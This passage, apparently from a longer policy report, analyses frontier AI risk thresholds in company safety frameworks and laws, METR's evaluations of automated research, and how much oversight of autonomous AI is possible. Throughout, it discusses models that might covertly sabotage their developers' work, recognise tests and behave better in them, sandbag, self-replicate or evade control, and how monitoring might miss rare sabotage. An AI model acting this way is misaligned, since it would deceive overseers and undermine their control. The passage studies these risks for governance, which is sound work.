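Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack, but its released models have safeguards against it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions these safeguards when explaining how models tested without them broke into real systems. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, and it calls that threshold exploratory. A model would cross it by systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to cause severe harm. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and deals with it through other rules, including limits on political campaigning.

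More surprisingly, none of the three has a threshold for self-replication, which is one of Critch and Krueger's routes to a system that people cannot stop. Anthropic had one in 2023 but reduced it to a "checkpoint" for further testing a year later, because it decided that the level it had set did not justify stronger safeguards. The four thresholds in its current policy do not include self-replication. OpenAI lists self-replication as a subject of research, along with *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming) and the ability to undermine safeguards.

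Google DeepMind's framework describes tracked levels as points where harm may be significant "but not severe". Oddly, its tracked level for stealth is the point at which Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Google DeepMind probably expects misalignment to become severe only when models can also speed up or automate AI research, since it says that its critical levels for research cover misalignment too. This is a substantive assumption about how a loss of control would happen, and it might not cover a system that used its stealth for something other than AI research.

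### What happens when a model crosses one

OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the second version, reports that the High level triggers security controls in all three categories, as well as safeguards against misuse by customers for weapons and cyberattack. According to the analysis, OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level.

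When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind calls for a *safety case*, a written argument that the company has made the risk acceptably low. Managers must accept it before the company releases the model externally. For the AI research levels, they must also accept it before high-risk internal use, such as letting the model automate more research. Development can continue in the meantime. The company recommends stronger security for the weights of more dangerous models, using a scale that RAND devised. For weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, the security should withstand insiders and well-resourced criminals. For full automation of research, the company recommends security two levels higher on that scale, because a thief with enough computing power could quickly use such a model to build much more powerful ones.

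Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, it promises to keep its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now. For new weapons, it will extend that protection to more kinds of use and tell policymakers about the most worrying threats. If a model could sabotage its developer's work, Anthropic must describe the model's abilities and tendencies and the company's monitoring. If AI automates research, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work, have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, and publish its findings for outside review. It also recommends that any developer whose AI automates research protect its weights even from the best-equipped states and guard against its own chief executive, but it doesn't promise to meet these standards alone.

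The largest change in Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite was to make its commitments depend on what competitors do. Earlier versions had committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of competitors. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. For a model that has crossed the research threshold, it commits to delay in two situations: when Anthropic has a clear lead, and when every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

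Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts the advocate Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic, one of which is that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

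Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would do little to stop the others. But the change means that a model can cross the policy's most serious threshold and trigger reports, reviews and better security without anyone having to stop. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also consider what competitors do. Google DeepMind may accept a release partly because similar models with weaker safeguards are already public, and OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. The safeguards required for a model could therefore become weaker from one year to the next without the model becoming less dangerous.

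The other revisions were smaller. OpenAI's second version cut its levels to the two that trigger action. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 introduced tracked levels, merged misalignment with AI research and raised the recommended security for the misuse levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, calls the new version an improvement overall but finds its new governance section thin. It also notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

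A developer can correctly recognise that a model has crossed a capability threshold and still fail to keep the required safeguards in place. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, the filters meant to catch requests about chemical and biological weapons.

### Claude Mythos 5 and automated research

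The AI research threshold matters most for the argument about superintelligence because it is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement. Evaluators have tried to apply such a threshold to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of which involved AI research, to quickly find an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. In a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

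METR could not establish an upper limit for Mythos 5 because it did not have enough hard tasks ready. It therefore combined its results with the trend in earlier models and some information from Anthropic, and concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Automating such projects requires much less ability than replacing every researcher at Anthropic, so METR's conclusion implies that Mythos 5 had not met that part of Anthropic's threshold. METR based this conclusion largely on how the model failed and where it stood on the trend, because the number of tasks it passed was not enough to decide the question.

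Evaluators say that a test has *saturated* when models score so well that it can no longer distinguish a model slightly above the test's upper limit from one far above it. According to the same commentary on Anthropic's risk report, the company's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated by August. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence.

For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic. METR (2026) lists this evidence as scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research report and a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Under the unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

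METR reassessed the July models in November with much greater access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. These findings are consistent because an early-warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before a model becomes dangerous. But the threshold has limited value as a warning if outside experts are still debating, almost four months later, whether the models had crossed it.

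The public can't settle the question either. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is a sensible concern, because evidence that AI speeds up research may also show how to do it. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

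### Thresholds that moved or arrived early

Until early 2026 Anthropic also had a lower threshold for research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The company admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective assessment than it would like. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy, which no longer included the entry-level threshold. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to keep what had worked, fix what hadn't and add transparency.

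Anthropic's rewritten policy removes an intermediate threshold on the way to full automation. The old threshold required the company to analyse the risk of misalignment and explain how it had dealt with it. Anthropic had already promised to do this for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whether or not it reached the threshold, and the new policy keeps a similar duty under the threshold for misaligned systems. These commitments allow a more charitable reading of the timing, which might otherwise suggest that Anthropic removed the threshold just as its models were about to reach it.

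Anthropic has had to clarify the remaining threshold more than once. Version 3.0 described AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, which need not double the rate of progress. In April, Anthropic said that it meant the rate of improvement. The policy now includes a numerical example. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined annual gain is 3 × 3, or ninefold. At double the rate of progress, two such years would fit into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

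In July Anthropic considered a case in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI researchers bring it back up to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, since a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in a row. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because overall progress is no faster than before. It reasons that if the two effects keep cancelling out, the trend may continue instead of accelerating.

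That reasoning is fair as a forecast, but the danger is that if the shortage ended, AI that had been making up for it would cause a sudden acceleration, which the threshold would capture only once the company saw or expected it. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", that is, to make measurable.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyberattack ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts. It did not have to prove that Astra could break into hardened systems around the world before raising the alarm, which is how a warning level should work, and announcing the conclusion within a day was commendable. But OpenAI's framework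 requires safeguards at the Critical level during development, so a company that discovers the danger only by testing a nearly finished model has discovered it late.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by late September both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. OpenAI has since released versions of Astra.

### Anthropic's case that misalignment risk was low

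A developer can try to draw out a model's abilities, but it is harder to establish that a model which could sabotage the developer's work will not do so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes the company's case in eight main claims, which fit together roughly as follows.

Anthropic argues first that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It knows of some misaligned behaviour but expects little harm from it. It thinks the models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has found, citing its experience with earlier models, its deliberate attempts to train bad behaviour into models, how it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. It also expects little harm from any misbehaviour that occurs only in particular circumstances. If something did go wrong, Anthropic argues, monitoring and other safeguards would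 probably prevent a catastrophe. Finally, it claims that it has considered enough kinds of threat and that nobody is likely to have made the models misaligned on purpose.

Anthropic is more confident in some of its claims than in others. It thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to contain a model with an undiscovered, pervasive misalignment, so its case depends heavily on there being no such model. The report also gives four ways the case could be wrong. The models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, or their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. They might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and behave better in them. Some kinds of misalignment might also be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

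In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

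A calculation with invented numbers shows why the reason for the agreement matters so much. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious misalignment nobody has found, a 2% chance that such a model is able to cause a catastrophe covertly, and a 40% chance that the safeguards then fail. The risk is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.04%. If the next model has the same chance of hidden misalignment and the same safeguards, but an 80% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe covertly, the risk rises fortyfold, to 1.6%.

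A judgement that a model is low risk because its abilities are limited stops being valid as models improve. METR's staff think models are improving quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Those abilities overlap with the ones a model would need to tamper with the training of its successors.

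METR's agreement is also weaker support than it may appear. The October review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it tested the company's reasoning more than its facts. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) then said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed. Outside review seems to have improved the company's reports, though reviewers can't supply evidence that nobody has.

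### Can these tests identify an existential threat?

The thresholds mark levels of harm well below extinction. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as Covid-19, which killed well under 1% of the world's population. A model could cross every weapons and cyberattack threshold in the table and still be unable to cause a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Anthropic includes existential threats in "catastrophic risk", and its threshold for sabotage refers to a later global catastrophe, but none of the three frameworks treats permanent disasters as a separate category.

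The thresholds are warning levels, so it makes sense to set them low. Tests also sometimes rule out one route to a catastrophe. A model that can't complete a research project won't start an intelligence explosion by itself soon. METR's judgement of Mythos 5 was reassuring only about that route, and it didn't show whether the model could help someone design a pathogen.

Laboratory tests also miss the dangers that come from a system's access and from weak defences in society. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage takes the most account of access, because it includes how much people rely on a system and what the system can reach. An unchanged model could cross that threshold because the company gave it more to do.

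Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model tries to sabotage its work in one task out of 10,000. A test with 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing (0.9999^1000). If the company uses the model for a million tasks a day, it can expect about 100 attempts daily. Larger tests would catch a model that misbehaves at random, but not necessarily one that recognises tests or misbehaves only in a situation the testers never thought of.

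Cotra thinks the science of loss-of-control risk is at a very early stage. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether a model scores well on alignment tests because it behaves well or because training taught it to do well on those tests. She worries that people are already discussing how to verify and audit companies' safety claims when the companies don't yet make claims precise enough to check.

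METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study examined the risk that some of these agents might start operating without their developers' permission. This approach comes closer to assessing systems where they work, with the access they have, but it depends on companies agreeing to take part.

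Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds on the way to automated research, with milder safeguards. The entry-level threshold it dropped in February was an earlier one, but by the time models approached it, deciding whether they had reached it also required judgement.

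## Thresholds in law and proposed hazard scales

Developers can revise their own thresholds at any time, but lawmakers need thresholds that a court can apply and that will still make sense after models change. Lawmakers have mostly used three kinds of measure: the harm a model might cause, the amount of computation used to train it, and a list of dangerous things it might do.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's text. The EU's AI Act is broader and vaguer, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models supplies much of the detail.

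| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident | Same as California | No figure. A "systemic risk" has a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
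| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | More than 10^25 operations, a presumption that the developer can contest |
| Listed dangers | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; evading the control of the developer or user | Same as California | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
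| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Every provider of a model with systemic risk |

In the two American laws, computation determines which models the law covers, and the harm figure determines which risks large developers must assess. Those developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but neither law requires anyone to stop after crossing a threshold.

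A good measure would be possible to take before any damage happens, rise with the danger to humanity's future, and be hard for developers to get around. None of the measures in use does well on all three.

### Fifty deaths

SB 53 covers any "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to 50 deaths, so it can apply before anyone is harmed. Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people, given a world population of about eight billion. The crash of a single full airliner can exceed the law's casualty threshold, and a bad hurricane can exceed its financial threshold, but humanity is virtually certain to recover from either.

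The purpose of SB 53 helps explain its low threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma for lawmakers. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore makes companies disclose evidence that later laws can use. A threshold of a million deaths would have left them with much less to disclose, and false alarms do little damage because the duty to disclose is a light burden.

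This explains why the figure is low but not why it is 50. The bill New York's legislature originally passed set the figure at 100, and amendments changed it to match California's, which suggests that agreement between the states mattered more than any particular figure. The same pair of numbers appears in the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from Representative Lori Trahan, and in a draft bill from Anthropic, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The shared threshold in these four texts is better evidence of copying than of consensus. The think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice.

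The definition excludes some existential outcomes because it requires a single incident that causes bodily harm or property damage. People could lose all influence over the future through the slow handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe, without any event that a court could identify. The EU's reference to harm to "society as a whole" might cover that case, but it is much harder to apply.

A developer can only forecast how many deaths a model might cause, and one that wanted fewer obligations could argue that a risk was not foreseeable or not material. California also excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. That exclusion is sensible for a recipe in a library book, but it is less clear how it applies to a model that gathers many scattered facts and explains how they fit together.

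### Counting operations

A developer can work out the computation before training starts. The standard estimate for a language model is six times the number of adjustable numbers in the model times the number of pieces of text it trains on. For a trillion adjustable numbers and 20 trillion pieces of text, this gives

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

which is just over the American line. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would need about 20 weeks. An inspector could check the developer's figure against the chips it owns and the electricity it uses.

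Fixed compute thresholds become less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If their methods become three times as efficient every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and 3.7 × 10^24 in the third year. That last figure is below both the European and American thresholds, though the model is just as capable. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related concern in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill. He objected that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

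A developer can also stay under a limit on training computation by training a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on some of the ability for a fraction of the computation, or by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which isn't training. California closes one gap by counting the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) along with the original run.

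Revenue tests create another gap. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act defines a "large" developer as one with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $3 billion would have extra duties under that bill but would be exempt from California's heaviest ones, regardless of its model's capabilities.

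A computation threshold is still an easy way to choose which developers to inspect, provided that someone keeps updating it. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates every year.

### Lists of dangerous abilities

The lists of risks come closest to describing what might threaten humanity. The European code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. California's list includes a model that evades its developer's control, but only as a cause of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A model that copied itself out of a laboratory but caused no harm might not qualify, though its escape could be a very important warning. A separate rule fills part of this gap by requiring a report when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk.

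Testing for these abilities is harder than listing them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, argues that there are no agreed methods for evaluating self-improvement, loss of control or even weapons capability. The framework would leave a government centre to develop those methods later, together with the companies it was evaluating. The critique also warns that if Congress overrode state laws before the methods were ready, there might be a period with no working rules.

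Existing laws often rely on the developer's own threshold and require the developer to publish it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The European code requires its signatories to define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. These requirements are better than voluntary promises because regulators can fine a developer that breaks its own rules. But the developer still chooses the threshold, and a model that underperforms in tests would appear to be below it.

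### Hazard levels from reactors and laboratories

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal that names no author, would have the government, rather than companies, set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set them jointly. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

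The proposal is modeled on two existing scales. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the harm could reach if radioactive material escaped, which is well beyond the site in category 1, across the site in category 2, and only close by in category 3. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, to 4, for viruses such as Ebola, and each level has its own rules for precautions such as air locks and protective suits.

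Nuclear categories work well because staff can often find the right one by arithmetic. They divide the amount of each radioactive material in the building by a published limit and add up the fractions. A building with 60% of one material's limit and 50% of another's scores 1.1, so it goes into the higher category, though neither material alone would put it there. AI needs a similar rule for combinations of moderate abilities, but nobody knows how to add 60% of a dangerous level of skill in biology to 50% of a dangerous level of skill in hacking. The nuclear sum works because both materials do harm through radiation, which has a common unit.

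The biological comparison has a different weakness. An AI system may behave better when it is being examined, and giving it access to resources such as a bank account can make it more dangerous. A virus can mutate, but it doesn't change in either of these ways. An AI system's level would therefore have to depend on its access as well as on the model.

The scale's usefulness as a measure of existential danger would depend on what the agencies put at the top. Neither of the scales it is modelled on has a level for the end of humanity. Testing against real incidents would help with the lower levels, but there is no incident to calibrate the highest. The best part of the proposal is that federal examiners would work inside the companies during development, with full access to the AI models. This would make evasion harder, because a developer would find it much harder to hide a worrying result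 from an examiner on site than to leave it out of a report.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three congressional bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model.

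Setting a threshold too low adds some paperwork if it triggers a report, but could keep a useful medical model from patients if it triggers a ban. Fifty deaths may therefore be a good threshold for disclosure but a poor one for prohibition, and a law that does both probably needs two thresholds.

### Limits on automated research

Anthropic's chief executive and Microsoft have proposed limits on how developers build AI, as well as on what it can do once built. Both are worried about recursive self-improvement.

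Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes "graduated boundaries" for autonomous AI research, which would tighten as systems became more autonomous and capable. People could still use AI to help with research they direct. Legislation would also give governments powers in advance to address dangers nobody has yet identified. Officials would start by demanding information, tests and monitoring, and could go as far as restricting a developer's computing power.

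Measuring how much AI research proceeds without human direction tracks one route to existential danger more closely than counting deaths or computation does. A laboratory in which AI designs each new generation of AI could be on the way to losing control without having hurt anyone. A developer can also see from its own records who chose an experiment's goals and who checked the results. The measure's weakness is that "human direction" could include cursory approval. An engineer who approves 960 experiments in an eight-hour day has 30 seconds for each, yet the company could truthfully tell a regulator that a person had approved every one.

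Testing before release would not be enough by itself, because a developer can use a model for research long before selling it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would partly account for this by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use too, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five elements for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI generally. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

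Unlike every threshold considered so far, a limit on the speed of AI progress can be set without knowing which level of capability is dangerous. If evaluators need six months to study each generation of models and a new one arrives every three months, then after two years they will have studied four generations out of eight. Holding developers to one generation every six months would let the evaluators keep up. But slower progress still reaches any given level eventually, so the limit only helps if people use the time to find out which level is dangerous and are willing to stop when they reach it.

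The speed of AI improvement is also hard to determine in advance. A regulator can estimate how fast AI improved last year, but self-improvement is worrying because next year's pace might be different. Someone also has to choose which kind of improvement to measure, which is one reason for the interest in OpenAI's proposal.

### Perplexity and the limit on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve human agency while still building smarter AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards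 before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

The suggested gauge is *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. Language models read text in small pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words, and give a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

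log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative natural log of the probabilities a model gave to the actual tokens. Lower scores are better. A model that gave the three tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that other training methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a vast body of text. Prediction might require ability because the best way to predict what follows "17 × 24 =", for example, is to multiply.

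The table below lists the scores OpenAI released, taken from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score into the probability the model typically gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
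| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

The differences look tiny, but they compound. Over 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 would give the actual text a probability about ten billion times higher than GPT-3.5 would. Yet nobody could have known from the scores alone that a model at 0.76 could do new mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. So a developer can measure a model's perplexity before release and still not know what it will be able to do.

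The score also doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the score reflects only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but score about the same, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason step by step. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have let GPT-5.2 through.

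Danger also depends on particular abilities, while perplexity is an average over all kinds of text. Removing every virology paper from the training data might make a model much less useful to a terrorist but barely change its perplexity on a general collection of writing. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that perplexity can't show what an agent will do once it has access to real systems.

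Log-perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. If two models' values of −ln *p* for a passage both add up to 100, they predict the passage equally well. But a model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.0, while one that splits it into 80 has a log-perplexity of 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the scores would still depend on which texts the companies used for testing.

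A perplexity limit would also give companies an incentive to make their models look less capable, the reverse of the usual incentive to cheat. Getting a worse score is easy. A developer could test on unusually unpredictable text, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and put all its effort into the later stages of training.

Perplexity has one advantage over counting operations. When developers find a more efficient way to train, the score improves even if the computation stays the same, so a limit based on perplexity wouldn't go out of date in the way that the limit of 10^26 operations will. Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, speaking personally, who makes this point, and Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls perplexity a natural metric to set limits around. O'Shei's title is also aimed at a stronger proposal than the one Pachocki made. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist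 calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", with further progress depending on how well developers understand their models. Under that plan, perplexity would determine when developers had to stop and check, which it might do reasonably well, and other tests would determine whether they could go on.

The scale is less suited to OpenAI's stated aim of limiting AI relative to people because it has no human baseline. A reader can't tell from a score of 0.7 how far a model exceeds a good chemist or a good general.

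OpenAI has not named a first limit either. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right about the proposal as it stands. A requirement that people can still monitor their models could become a real limit, but only after somebody decides how much monitoring is enough and gets OpenAI's competitors to agree.

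### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Better measurements would not settle where to set the threshold. Even if everyone agreed that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, an average of about 800,000 deaths a year, they could still disagree about whether to allow it. Someone who expected the model to save a million lives a year through new medicines might accept the risk, while someone else might refuse because extinction would also prevent all future generations.

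Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would pay licensed outside auditors to judge whether their precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Unless the law or the regulator defines "acceptable", these private auditors will decide how much danger the public should live with, and the law's wording will make that choice look like a technical one.

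Nuclear regulators have set their threshold more openly. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that accidents at a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident. The commission had to choose this number because no experiment could have produced it, but engineers could then use records of how often pumps and valves fail to estimate whether a reactor met it. Legislators could also choose a number for AI, but auditors would have no comparable records for judging whether a model met it.

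The objection that acceptable risk is a political choice is correct, but it supports having elected governments set thresholds, not abandoning them. OpenAI concedes that the choice is political when it leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. It is harder to say which society should decide, because California's legislature represents about 39 million people, while an existential catastrophe that began in a California laboratory would affect all eight billion people on Earth.

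## Can AI systems keep running and correct their errors without people?

People who disagree about the threshold often disagree first about the factual question of whether an AI system could keep running and correct its own errors without human help. MIRI expects that a superintelligence could, while Richards and colleagues expect machines to need people for a long time. RAND's four requirements include running without human maintainers, and replication speed can make a program unstoppable only if the program can copy itself. Researchers can now test some of these abilities, but far from all of them.

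### What error correction is worth

Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the plan. If the system can't correct its mistakes, its chance of finishing is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If it notices and repairs 99% of them, without becoming more skilled at any step, only about one step in 10,000 stays wrong, and its chance of finishing rises to 0.9999^1000, or about 90%.

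| Share of mistakes the system repairs | Chance that a step goes wrong for good | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 90% |

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, which often isn't true. A system with a false belief about who controls a dam will make the same mistake at every step that involves the dam, and will find nothing wrong when it checks its work. If there is a 20% chance that the plan depends on a false belief that would make it fail, the 90% falls to about 72%.

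It also assumes that the system repairs mistakes before they do lasting harm, but in a plan against people, some mistakes would give the plan away. If 100 of the 1,000 steps have to go right the first time, the chance of success drops from 90% to about 33%, even though the system still repairs 99% of its other errors. Close monitoring therefore helps partly by increasing the number of steps at which a mistake would expose the plan. None of this protects against a catastrophe that takes only one or two steps, such as a mistaken missile launch.

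METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that AI agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR measures this with what it calls a time horizon. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, METR fits a curve of roughly this form to each agent's results:

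P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

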